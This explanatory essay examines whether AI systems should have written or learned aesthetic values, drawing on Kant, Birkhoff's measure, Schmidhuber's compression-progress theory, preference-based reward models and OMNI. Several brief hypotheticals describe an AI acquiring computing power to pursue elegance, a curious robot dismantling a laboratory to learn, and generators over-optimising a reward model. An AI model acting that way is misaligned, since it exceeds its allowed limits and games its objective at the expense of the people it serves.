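# Whether AI systems should have specified or learned aesthetic values

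## What aesthetic values are and how an AI system can come to have them

Aesthetic value is the worth something has for its beauty, elegance, interest or similar qualities, as distinct from its usefulness or moral worth. AI systems now produce many stories, pictures and mathematical proofs, and two works that meet every technical requirement can still differ in how good they are to read or look at. To determine which one a system delivers, its designers can write down a standard of beauty, train the system on people's judgements, or let it form its own preferences. The choice among these approaches is partly technical and partly philosophical, since philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what makes a judgement of beauty right.

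### Taste, beauty and elegance

Taste is a person's or a system's disposition to judge some things aesthetically better than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste* traces the word's popularity to the eighteenth century, when philosophers compared judging poems and paintings with judging food. The comparison has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) takes two marks of a judgement of taste from Immanuel Kant: it rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and it claims to be correct. Someone who enjoys Canary wine, Kant's example, does not think that a person who dislikes it is mistaken. But someone who finds Shakespeare's sonnets beautiful thinks that a reader who is unmoved by them is mistaken, and would think so even if most readers were unmoved.

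For Kant, someone who calls a thing beautiful claims to be correct, so a system that accurately predicts what most people like may still be wrong about what is beautiful. Pleasure matters less, at least at first, because a system can have taste in the thin sense of a disposition to judge without enjoying anything.

Something can be beautiful without being morally good or useful. In *The Art of Misalignment*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Alice Helliwell gives the example of Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*, which readers admire as an aesthetic achievement while recognising its ethical problems. *Mathematics in art, for art and as art* (2025) describes mathematicians who work only for the beauty of what they find, some of whom objected to the idea that their work had any other use.

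People have long spoken of beauty in things that cannot be seen or heard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), Francis Hutcheson counted theorems among the objects of taste in 1725 and saw no need to argue for it. Mathematicians praise proofs and theories for their elegance, which they often link with brevity, surprise and insight. Elegance also affects which problems people enjoy. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), the three most common reasons participants gave for finding International Mathematical Olympiad problems interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution free of sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

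### Two proofs and an objective that cannot choose between them

Suppose a system looks for proofs and has found two for the formula 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2.

One method is to write the sum forwards, write it backwards underneath, and add each column. The first column is 1 + n, the next is 2 + (n − 1), and so on, so each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. The two rows together total n(n + 1), so one row is n(n + 1)/2.

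The other works by induction. The formula holds for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it holds for some number k, then adding the next term gives k(k+1)/2 + (k+1) = (k+1)(k+2)/2, which is the formula for k + 1. Since it holds for 1, it also holds for 2, then 3, and every whole number after that.

Both proofs are valid, and a person can reasonably prefer either. Pairing produces the formula and shows where the n + 1 and the half come from. Induction can confirm the formula only after someone has guessed it, but the same method also works for the sum of the squares, where adding the forward and backward rows no longer gives equal columns.

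A system's preferences depend largely on its objective, the quantity its designers build or train it to increase, also called a reward or utility function. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a language model writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The reward R(x, y) is 1 if the text y proves the theorem x, and 0 otherwise, so a proof by pairing and a proof by induction of the same theorem both earn 1. A system trained on this reward alone will still produce one of the two, and whatever makes it favour that one functions as a taste.

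The wider worry about AI and human values also begins with objectives. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe alignment as ensuring that an AI system reliably acts in accordance with the values of one or more people. The standard cautionary example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which therefore treats everything else, including people, as a means to make more. Discussions of alignment usually concern moral values, but Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, observes that the proposed solutions target human values in general, so the problem includes aesthetic values whether or not anyone intended it to.

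### Four ways to acquire a taste

Designers can put a formula for beauty, or for some part of it, into the objective itself. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) comes close to this. It reports that provers trained only on correctness write convoluted proofs full of redundant steps, so its reward depends on a proof's length as well as its correctness. It favors short proofs for practical reasons. People follow them more easily, computers process them faster, and other models learn more from them. Treating length as a measure of elegance is a further step, and the two proofs of the sum formula show the difficulty. They are about the same length in English, but induction may well be shorter in Lean, where it comes with the definition of the whole numbers and routine commands can do the algebra. A system rewarded for brevity would then choose induction, even if its designers admired the pairing proof more.

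Another candidate besides length is Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress, which counts the bits an observer saves by finding a better way to encode what it has already seen. Written rules can also serve in place of a formula. *Theory as Architecture*, Sims's comparison of five AI art systems, describes the drawing program AARON, for which Harold Cohen wrote about 300 rules of composition and figure drawing over nearly five decades. Cohen eventually found that a simple colour algorithm did as well as rules he had accumulated over twenty years. AARON had no way to discover this itself, because only Cohen could change its rules.

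Guidance in ordinary words is less precise. A language model would probably choose pairing if told to prefer the proof that shows why the formula is true, and induction if told to prefer the most routine argument. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions change models' proofs. Their benchmark, ProofRank, compares models' solutions to 382 competition problems on measures such as conciseness and how easy the argument is to follow. When prompts asked for a particular style, nearly every model moved in that direction compared with its results under neutral instructions. The strongest request for brevity also lowered the median model's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, because the shortened proofs skipped steps that needed an argument.

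The ranking of the models barely changed under five of the six prompts, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. Each model shifted its style but kept much of it. This is to be expected because a phrase like "shows why" doesn't specify a procedure. How a model applies the phrase depends on its training, so models with different training can apply it differently. The standard set by written guidance is therefore partly learned, even when it looks fully specified.

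When nobody can put an aesthetic standard into words, designers can train a system on human judgements. They collect people's choices and usually fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. The AI artist Botto works partly this way. A community votes on its images, and the votes train a taste model that pre-selects later candidates. For mathematics, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered votes and accepted answers from a question-and-answer site, along with decisions about which contributions to admit to mathlib, a library of Lean proofs. A system trained on such records would choose between pairing and induction according to its judges' preferences. It might favour pairing if the judges were voters who read for insight, or induction if they were maintainers who have to keep a library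 running. Combining the two groups' judgements could produce a taste that neither group holds.

Preferences can also form without anyone choosing them. Helliwell notes that computer vision systems can rely on texture more than shape when sorting pictures, while people do the reverse. She suggests that such a system might come to treat texture as a mark of value, or pick up a liking for green from people's liking for landscapes with trees. This is conjecture, since a system can sort by texture without judging one texture better than another, but habits in what systems produce are easy to find. Petrov and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as wordy as they needed to be, and that models often used coordinates or complex numbers on geometry problems where the human solutions used other methods. Presumably nobody selected these habits as a matter of taste.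 A prover trained only on validity could similarly come to favor induction because it had worked on more of its practice problems, and then use it where pairing was available.

Designers can also invite this deliberately. Simon Colton built The Painting Fool to generate its own rules for scoring scenes. One association it found was between pencils and bleakness. Sims objects that the program cannot explain why this association matters aesthetically, so it has found a statistical regularity but no reason for a judgement.

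Real systems tend to fall between fully specified and fully learned taste. AICAN, an image generator in Sims's comparison, has a written objective to produce images that stay close to existing art but whose style is as hard to classify as possible. It learns from examples what existing art and its styles look like. ProofRank measures conciseness with a written formula, dividing the number of words in a proof by the number left after a language model shortens it. The result therefore also depends on a learned judgement about which words the argument can spare.

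To measure how much the learned part adds, Spangher and colleagues predicted the same human preferences with programs alone, with programs and written criteria applied by a language model, and with a model trained directly on the texts and preferences. In mathematics, the directly trained model outperformed the combination of programs and written criteria by 8 to 26 per cent, depending on the task. They claim to have ruled out several explanations for this gap, but not to have shown that it consists of knowledge people cannot express. Even the version that uses programs alone involves some learning, because a trained model sets how much each program's result counts.

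### What the taste is for

How a system acquires its aesthetic values doesn't determine what role they play. A taste learned from millions of votes can guide everything a system does, and a formula can serve as a final check on its output. The risk depends heavily on which role the values play.

If the proof-finder valued elegance for its own sake, as a final goal, it would keep looking for more elegant proofs after its users had the one they needed. It would also have a reason to acquire computing power for the search, much as the paperclip maximiser has a reason to acquire metal. It would give no weight to anything its objective leaves out, which becomes more dangerous as a system grows more capable. Kant thought that judging a thing beautiful does not create a desire to do anything in particular, and called the judgement "merely contemplative". A system that maximises beauty, by contrast,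 would act to produce more of it.

Elegance can also guide a search. The system tries symmetrical arguments first, finds the pairing, and passes it to Lean, which accepts or rejects it on grounds other than elegance. A bad guide wastes time and may leave a good but ugly proof undiscovered, but it cannot get a false theorem past the checker. That protection is missing where no independent check exists, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that people who pursue mathematical beauty in explaining the physical world risk causing immense harm. It also claims that beauty has no relevance there, which goes further than the warning requires, because elegance can still be a useful guide if someone tests the results.

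As an output standard, elegance is a test that finished products must pass. Each mistake then affects only one product, as when the test rejects a good proof or accepts a dull one. Petrov and colleagues compared only correct proofs, because models that fail to solve a problem often write something that looks elegant but is wrong. When they dropped that condition, ratings fell for the five most accurate models in 18 of 20 combinations of model and measure, and rose for the other eight in 26 of 32. A test for elegance without an earlier check for validity would reward elegant but invalid work. If designers train the system to pass the test, passing it becomes the objective, and the risks of using elegance as an objective return.

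Sims considers it a weakness for an art system to use taste only to filter finished work, because someone can replace the filter without changing the process that makes the pictures. He wants aesthetic theory to shape that process itself. For safety, though, a replaceable filter is an advantage, because people can remove it if they come to regret it.

The main positions differ over where an AI system's taste should come from. Some would specify a written standard, because people can inspect, debate and correct it. Others would have the system learn from people, who often recognise beauty without being able to define it. A third view is that designers should build in no single taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, writing about values in general, support this view by proposing many AI systems, each following standards that the people concerned have agreed for its role. Others would let systems form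 their own tastes, at least partly. Helliwell favours this because a machine that always gave people what they already liked would leave no room for another Van Gogh.

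## The case for building in a formula for beauty

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed a formula for beauty in 1933. As Douchová explains in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (2015), he thought of aesthetic experience as an effort followed by a reward. Attending to an object takes more effort the more complex it is, and the order an observer finds in it repays the effort. He therefore defined the aesthetic measure M as order divided by complexity:

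M = O/C

Birkhoff defined O and C separately for each narrow class of objects, such as vases or polygons that could serve as tiles. For a polygon, C is the number of straight lines on which its sides lie. O is a sum of points for features such as symmetry and balance, minus points for unpleasing ones such as very narrow angles. A square resting on one side has four lines. It gets 1 point for mirror symmetry, 1 for balance, 2 for rotational symmetry and 2 because all its sides are horizontal or vertical, so M = O/C = 6/4 = 1.5. An equilateral triangle scores 7/6. No polygon scores higher than the square, so a system that designed tiles to maximise M would always draw a square.

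Birkhoff warned that this kind of reasoning "becomes a mere game if carried too far". In the 1930s and 1940s psychologists asked volunteers which shapes they preferred, and their answers mostly didn't match his scores. Douchová thinks these results need to be re-examined carefully, because people's preferences can reflect memories and uses that Birkhoff deliberately excluded. Even so, Birkhoff chose the points himself, and someone who gave symmetry a different weight would get a different ranking.

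### Beauty as a short description

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, replaces Birkhoff's points with a single quantity, the number of bits an observer needs to describe something. *Conceptualizing Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure Using Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity* connects the two approaches by analysing order and complexity in paintings with two standard measures of information. One of them, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. No general method can find that program, so Schmidhuber uses the best description a particular observer has found so far.

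Let L(x, t) be the number of bits the observer needs at time t to encode x. In this notation, the definitions in Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) come to:

Beauty: B(x, t) = −L(x, t)

Interestingness: I(x, t) = dB/dt = −dL/dt

The minus sign makes beauty rise as the description gets shorter. The paper calls beauty "proportional" to the number of bits, but all its examples require the opposite relationship. The formula compares only things the observer already treats as comparable, such as two faces or two proofs of one theorem, because otherwise a blank page would be more beautiful than any painting.

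An observer who has seen many faces can store a typical face once and describe each new face by how it differs. A face close to the typical one takes few extra bits to describe, so by this definition of beauty it is more beautiful. It is interesting only while the observer is still learning what makes it simple. After that, dL/dt is zero and the face is no longer interesting, although it is as beautiful as before.

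Schmidhuber turns these definitions into a design for an agent, which does four things:

1. It stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.
2. It compresses that history with a program that keeps learning, for example a neural network that predicts some parts of the history from others.
3. It receives a reward whenever the compressed history gets shorter, in proportion to the number of bits saved.
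4. It uses reinforcement learning, a method of finding out by trial and error which actions bring reward, to choose the actions it expects to bring the largest further savings.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, gives a formula for the reward in step 3. In its simplest form it is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

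where h is the history, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after it improves, and C is the number of bits each needs to reproduce h. Both compressors have to work on the same history. If the old one encoded yesterday's history and the new one encoded today's, which is longer, an agent could learn a great deal and still appear to have got worse.

C also includes the length of the compressing program, so an agent gains nothing by memorising its data, since that only moves the bits from the encoded history into the program. Designers can still give the agent ordinary goals by adding an external reward to r, such as a point for each theorem proved.

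### Noise, a blank screen and a hidden rule

Suppose the agent watches three screens, each showing 1,000 bits. The first shows white noise, with each bit set by a fair coin toss. The second stays blank, so every bit is 0, and the agent has seen blank screens before. The third follows a rule the agent does not yet know. Its first ten bits are arbitrary but not all 0, and each later bit is 1 if the bits three and ten places before it differ and 0 if they match.

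The third sequence has nearly as many 0s as 1s and does not repeat within its 1,000 bits, so an agent that looks only for common symbols or repeated stretches would mistake it for noise. Once the agent finds the rule, it needs ten bits to encode the start and perhaps fifty to encode the rule. The code lengths would be roughly as follows.

| Screen | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
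|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Blank screen | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

The agent earns no reward from the noise because noise almost never contains a regularity to find. There are 2^1000 sequences of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. The agent earns no reward from the blank screen because it already has a short description of it. Only the third screen has a regularity that the agent can learn but hasn't yet.

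The reward on the third screen stops because the agent can save each bit only once. Suppose the agent shortens its code from 1,000 bits to 60 in several stages, with lengths L0, L1, L2 and so on. The rewards are L0 − L1, then L1 − L2, and the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the first length minus the last. No route to the rule can earn more than 940 bits, and no discovery about this sequence could earn more than 1,000. Another 1,000 bits from the same rule would earn nothing, since the old compressor already predicts them, so the agent has to look for something new to keep earning.

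*Driven by Compression Progress* describes how Schmidhuber came to reward agents for improving their predictions. His first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward whenever their predictions failed. He optimistically assumed that a failed prediction meant there was something to learn. But such an agent would watch white noise forever, because it can never predict noise. In 1991 he changed the reward to depend on how much the predictor improved.

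The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which rewards the number of bits saved and gives no extra credit for depth. An agent that had never seen a blank screen, and began by storing all 1,000 zeros, would earn 980 bits for noticing that they were all the same, more than it earns for finding the much harder hidden rule. The reward also doesn't depend on where the regularity comes from, so someone could satisfy the agent by encrypting simple data and then revealing the key.

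### Why build the drive in

*Driven by Compression Progress* argues that an agent with external goals may benefit from a built-in taste because learning to be curious could take too long. The paper accepts that the universal learning algorithms computer scientists have described would, given enough time, learn to be curious if curiosity helped them reach their goals. But the proofs that these algorithms are optimal ignore constant factors, so a method can be optimal in theory and still be hopelessly slow in practice. A real agent performs a fixed number of operations per second and may very rarely receive an external reward.

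A theorem prover rewarded only for valid proofs could make a million attempts at a hard theorem, earn nothing, and learn nothing about which attempts came closer. If it were also rewarded for compression, it would earn something for discovering a lemma that shortened many of its stored arguments, even while the theorem remained unproved.

Schmidhuber concludes that designers should "prewire" the drive so that agents don't have to learn it from scratch. He cites earlier experiments in which agents with a curiosity reward collected external reward faster.

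The argument assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve its tasks. Schmidhuber states this assumption and sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". That risk is serious for a system that acts in the world. A robot that could learn a great deal by taking a laboratory apart would have a reason to do so, and its designers would have to use the external reward to give it a stronger reason not to.

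The argument is also about efficiency. It would support building in any general, easily computed guide to what is worth learning, even one unrelated to beauty. To connect efficiency with beauty, Schmidhuber needs the further claim that the same drive explains what people value in art, science and mathematics.

### Art, science and mathematics as by-products

Schmidhuber's clearest example is physics. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the description of every recorded falling apple. Einstein's general relativity shortened descriptions further by accounting for observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large reduction of this sort a discovery. He thinks pure mathematicians work the same way and find a simple proof beautiful because it has a short description in the formal language they use.

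*Driven by Compression Progress* argues that artists, like scientists, look for regularities that nobody has noticed. The main difference, according to the paper, is that scientists write the regularity down. A painter might combine familiar objects so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts would separately. A person looking at the painting may feel this progress in compression as pleasure without being able to tell which memories have become easier to encode. If this is right, it would explain why people often recognise beauty but cannot define it.

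His best everyday example is music. Someone choosing a song will avoid one they have just heard ten times in a row, because they can predict all of it, and one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange, because they cannot find any pattern in it. They do best with a song unfamiliar enough to surprise them but familiar enough for them to pick up its pattern quickly. This seems true to how people listen, but many other theories of taste would predict the same thing.

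The evidence for the wider claim is thin. Schmidhuber offers a drawing of a woman's face whose main features follow a simple geometric grid, which he found after hundreds of failed attempts, and he reports that some people consider it beautiful. He also recalls learning to juggle as an adult and seeing himself grin in the mirror whenever he improved. A study by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi gives stronger support. It used a related measure of how much an observation changes a learner's beliefs. *Driven by Compression Progress* reports that this measure explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches, but people look at many things they do not find beautiful.

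Schmidhuber describes much of his evidence as anecdotal and proposes a direct test, in which people would learn to predict a sequence of events and rate how rewarding they found it as they learned. His theory predicts that the pleasure will be greatest when their predictions improve fastest, and will disappear when the predictions are perfect or stop improving.

### One rule, many tastes

Birkhoff tried to remove the observer from his measure, so a square scores 1.5 whoever is looking at it. Schmidhuber's formula takes the observer as a parameter, and he argues that any objective theory of good art must do so because people differ in their senses, their memories and how they learn. For example, Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than many pop songs, presumably because most listeners cannot hear its structure, while people who have studied its principles tend to appreciate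 it more. For the same reason, Schmidhuber sees no need in *Driven by Compression Progress* for the ideal balance between the expected and the unexpected that some earlier art theorists had looked for.

Two agents with the same formula for beauty could have opposite tastes in the two proofs that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2 if their histories differed. The pairing argument also works for other evenly spaced lists. In 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, for example, the first and last numbers add up to 19, as do the middle two, so the total is 38. An agent that had stored thousands of such sums would save many bits by finding the pairing argument. An agent whose history consisted mainly of statements about every whole number, most of them with no such symmetry, might save more by finding induction.

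A designer who builds in this formula therefore specifies how the agent's taste should form, but not what the agent should like. The framework also leaves open the choice of compressor and reinforcement learning algorithm, both of which affect what the agent can learn and so what it will like. This limits how far people can inspect the standard. They can read the formula quickly, but to know what the agent will find interesting, they would also need to know what it has seen and how it learns, and the answer would change as it learned more.

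The theory also explains disagreement in an unusual way. Kant held that a reader who is unmoved by Shakespeare's sonnets is mistaken. For Schmidhuber, that reader may have a different compressor from a reader who is moved, in which case neither is wrong. The unmoved reader can still be wrong in a sense, because the sonnets may contain a learnable pattern that they haven't noticed. But someone who has learned every pattern in the sonnets will also find them boring, and under the theory that is not a mistake.

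### Predicting what will be interesting

The reward formula is hard to use in practice because a system can measure compression progress only after it has done the learning. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider this problem for systems that improve themselves by repeatedly producing their own tasks or training data and learning from them. Such a system has to decide what to work on next, and it can't use compression progress directly to make that choice. Training on everything to see what yields progress would take far too much computation.

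The 2008 agent was supposed to deal with this by learning to predict its own rewards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons this is hard. What interests the agent changes as it learns, so its predictions go out of date. Each example of progress may require a whole round of training. And when the agent learns from many pieces of data at once, it can rarely tell which produced the improvement.

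They therefore redefine interestingness as expected future progress, meaning the number of bits an observer can expect to save by putting more effort into something. This is closer to ordinary usage, since people tend to call a thing interesting when they suspect there is more to find out about it. The expected saving is hard to estimate in advance, and the only evidence always available is how the work has gone so far.

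To study this mathematically, they imagine joining a new object to everything the system already knows, as one long string x, and consider K^r(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x within r steps. With very few steps, the shortest program just contains a copy of x. As r increases, shorter programs become possible, and each sudden drop in length represents a breakthrough. A breakthrough may come from a pattern within the new object itself, but they care most about objects that make the system's existing knowledge shorter to describe, or that existing knowledge helps to explain.

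Their main theorem concerns the time since the last breakthrough, which they call the stagnation length. They measure it in bits of model complexity. If the last breakthrough came from a model m bits long, and the observer has since considered all models shorter than t bits without another, the stagnation length is t − m. For data n bits long, the probability of any further breakthrough is then

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

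Leaving aside the O(log n) term, each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of another breakthrough. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs barely affect that chance. Existing systems, by contrast, often choose tasks by the size of their most recent progress.

The theorem is informative only when the stagnation is much longer than log n, because its O(log n) term allows the probability to be wrong by a factor of some power of n. For a string of 1,000 bits, log n is about 10, so an error of that size could cancel ten bits of stagnation.

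The result also depends on which objects the observer is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions about this, called priors. The length prior treats objects as strings typed at random. The algorithmic prior treats them as the outputs of programs typed at random, so objects with short descriptions are more common. The speed prior is similar to the algorithmic prior, but it also makes objects rarer if they take a long time to compute.

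The formula above holds for the length prior, and approximately for the algorithmic prior when there is plenty of room left for compression. But expected progress differs greatly between priors. Suppose the observer's best description of the data is 100 bits longer than t, the limit of its search so far. A further breakthrough is then about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and its expected saving is about 50 bits instead of 2. This makes expected progress about 2,475 times as large. Under the speed prior, expected progress is close to zero, because the observer would already have found any regularity that was common in such a world.

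These proofs use a measure of time that no real computer could reach. To convert bits of complexity into steps, they rely on the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops, and which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore checked whether the same pattern appears on three very simple kinds of computer, each running for at most 100,000 steps:

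- 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a word and add others at the end. They ran about 120 million programs.
- Rule 110, in which each cell in a row of 512 updates according to its own state and its neighbours'. They ran about 34 million programs.
- Brainfuck, a programming language of which they used seven instructions. They ran about 2.3 billion programs.

They ran every program up to a fixed length and looked for outputs that several programs produced at different speeds. For those outputs, they could see how the shortest description changed as the permitted running time increased. On all three computers, recent progress predicted further progress, and the longer progress had stalled, the less was expected. The effect was especially clear under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior did better than the theorem predicts, since realistic running times are far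 shorter than those of the Busy Beaver function.

The tests support the theorem for the outputs of tiny programs, which have little in common with songs or proofs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect weather, living organisms and the Mandelbrot set to behave differently, because these seem to have new regularities at every scale. In such cases, a long record of discoveries may predict further ones better than the date of the latest does. The two also suggest that mathematical proofs might call for a prior under which steady progress over many breakthroughs is likely. An agent that considered only how recent the last discovery was would give up on old open problems, including some that would eventually be solved.

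The result therefore depends on the choice of prior. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Position* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes the link between past and future progress as highly sensitive to the kinds of objects a system encounters. The later version predicts that mature systems will develop their own assumptions for each domain, such as music or mathematics. It rejects using a language model to guess what people would find interesting, because people and machines may learn most from different things. The formula would then fix what the agent tries to predict, and experience would determine its predictions and therefore most of its taste.

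### What the theory leaves out

Schmidhuber does not claim to cover everything that people call beautiful. *Driven by Compression Progress* gives the examples of a hot bath on a cold day, which may feel beautiful because it satisfies a bodily need, and a song that someone loves because it reminds them of their first kiss. The theory covers neither, because the pleasure in both cases comes from something other than learning. It also separates an artist's pleasure in making a new work from any desire for praise or money. Birkhoff similarly excluded an object's usefulness from his measure.

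Leaving out the bath barely weakens the theory, since Kant would have classed it, like the Canary wine, as merely pleasant. The song is harder to leave out, because memories and associations are part of what many people value in music, and a listener may be unable to separate them from the melody.

The drive that Schmidhuber recommends also rewards interestingness rather than beauty as his theory defines it. In the absence of external reward, he writes, "known beauty is boring". People often return to music they know by heart, at weddings and funerals for example. The agent could recognise such music as beautiful, because it would need very few bits to encode it, but its curiosity would give it no reason to play the music again. Designers who wanted the agent to care about familiar things would have to add that through the external reward, and Schmidhuber's formula does not specify how.

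## The case for learning taste from people, and the objection to a single taste

The case for learned taste is that people recognise beauty more reliably than they define it. Someone choosing a song for a funeral, for example, can usually tell which of two they would rather hear, even if they cannot explain why. Supporters of this approach therefore collect people's judgements and fit a model to them instead of looking for a formula. The model can learn anything that affects the judgements and is detectable in the work, including widely shared associations, which Birkhoff and Schmidhuber left out.

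The argument holds only if people's judgements contain a pattern that written standards miss and a model can learn that pattern from examples. Spangher and colleagues' comparison supports both claims for mathematics, since a model that learned directly from people's preferences predicted them better than programs and written criteria did. But the pattern may be something other than beauty, because people also choose what is familiar, easy to read or by someone they admire, and a model learns whatever predicts their choices.

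### From choices to a reward model

Designers often ask people to choose between two things rather than rate each one. One reader's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, but both can say which proof they prefer. Suppose 100 readers compare the two proofs that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2, and 73 prefer pairing to induction. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that turns such choices into scores. If A has the score r_A and B has the score r_B, the probability that a person chooses A is

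P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If pairing scores 1 more than induction, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, which matches the readers' choices.

Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 100, so a score below zero doesn't by itself mean that people dislike something. The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If a third proof scores 1 less than induction, it scores 2 less than pairing, and about 88 per cent of readers should prefer pairing to the third proof.

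With only a few proofs, designers could simply count votes. They need a reward model because a system that generates proofs or pictures will produce new ones that nobody has voted on. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a text or picture and returns a score. For each pair that people have compared, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the network scores the work that people chose 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the other work 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Over many pairs, the network learns to give higher scores to features that chosen works tend to have. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to name those features, but this also means that nobody may know whether the readers chose pairing for its insight or for its lack of algebra.

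Designers can then train a generator against the reward model. The generator produces several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Designers often add a penalty for moving too far from the generator's original behaviour. In the standard version, the best possible result under that penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

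where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the generator originally used pairing and induction equally often. With β = 1 it would use pairing 73 per cent of the time, just as the readers would. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.2, it would use pairing 99 per cent of the time. A preference that a quarter of the readers don't share would become something the generator does almost always.

This happens even when the reward model has learned the readers' choices perfectly. When it hasn't, hard training can also cause over-optimisation, where the generator produces outputs that score well but people would not want.

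### Asking a language model what people find interesting

Collecting new votes for every kind of work is slow, but language models have already been trained on a great deal of what people have written about their likes and dislikes. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose tasks for open-ended learning, in which an agent is supposed to keep acquiring new and interesting skills indefinitely.

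Such an agent often chooses tasks by learning progress, or how fast its success rate is changing. This resembles Schmidhuber's reward and has a similar weakness. An agent could keep learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways forever, because each arrangement is new and learnable. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to define novelty or diversity failed because agents satisfied the measure without doing anything people would value, for example by producing many solutions with only superficial differences. They quote the American judge Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it" and propose to model that kind of judgement directly.

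Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how fast the agent's success rate on each task is rising or falling. A falling rate counts too, so that the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. Give the tasks with the fastest change the most practice.
3. Tell a language model what the environment contains and which tasks the agent already does well, show it a few examples of interesting choices, and ask which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
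4. Multiply the weight of every task the model considers boring by 0.001.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. The agent had 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting materials and making tools. The researchers added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the difficult ones, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote 14 per cent of its practice to the interesting ones. With perfect labels from the language model, their share would rise to 99 per cent.

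In the experiments, agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. They also did better in BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated household for robots.

The Crafter test was fairly easy for the language model, however. The researchers decided which tasks were interesting, and they made the boring ones by repeating the interesting ones with different numbers. A short rule against such repeats would also have removed them. The language model does have a real advantage, since it needs only a new description for each environment, while someone would have to write a new rule. The test shows that GPT-3 could recognise repetition, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 shared people's taste in cases where people disagree. Mathematics offers a harder test, because researchers can compare a model's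 judgments of what is interesting with those of people who know the subject.

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model invent the tasks as well. The model cannot consider every earlier task at once, so a second step compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. The paper also justifies this step on the grounds that language models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing a good one, much as many people can recognise a good song but few can write one.

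Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection, that people and machines may learn most from different things, is strong if the aim is for the agent to learn as fast as possible. It is weaker if people will have to live with what the agent makes, because then the system should also make things that interest them.

### Guidance in ordinary words

Designers can also tell a language model what to value. *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is a long document in which the AI company Anthropic describes the values and character it wants its model Claude to have. It includes the hope that Claude will be able to appreciate the beauty of the world, but it doesn't give a formula for beauty or a list of beautiful things.

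Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution is used in training and that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The company expects that explaining its reasons thoroughly will make good values more likely, but accepts that Claude's outputs may not always live up to those values.

A sentence about appreciating beauty can affect a model only if the model already connects the word "beauty" with particular poems, landscapes and proofs. Such a sentence could not affect a model trained only on records of chess games.

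Language models seem to have learned such connections. Hu, in *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity*, argues that models trained on text and pictures from the internet have absorbed people's ideas of what is beautiful, moving or funny, because their training data includes art criticism, music theory and poetry. Hu considers this almost true by definition. But the data over-represents Western, educated and wealthy societies, so the models have absorbed some societies' ideas more than others'.

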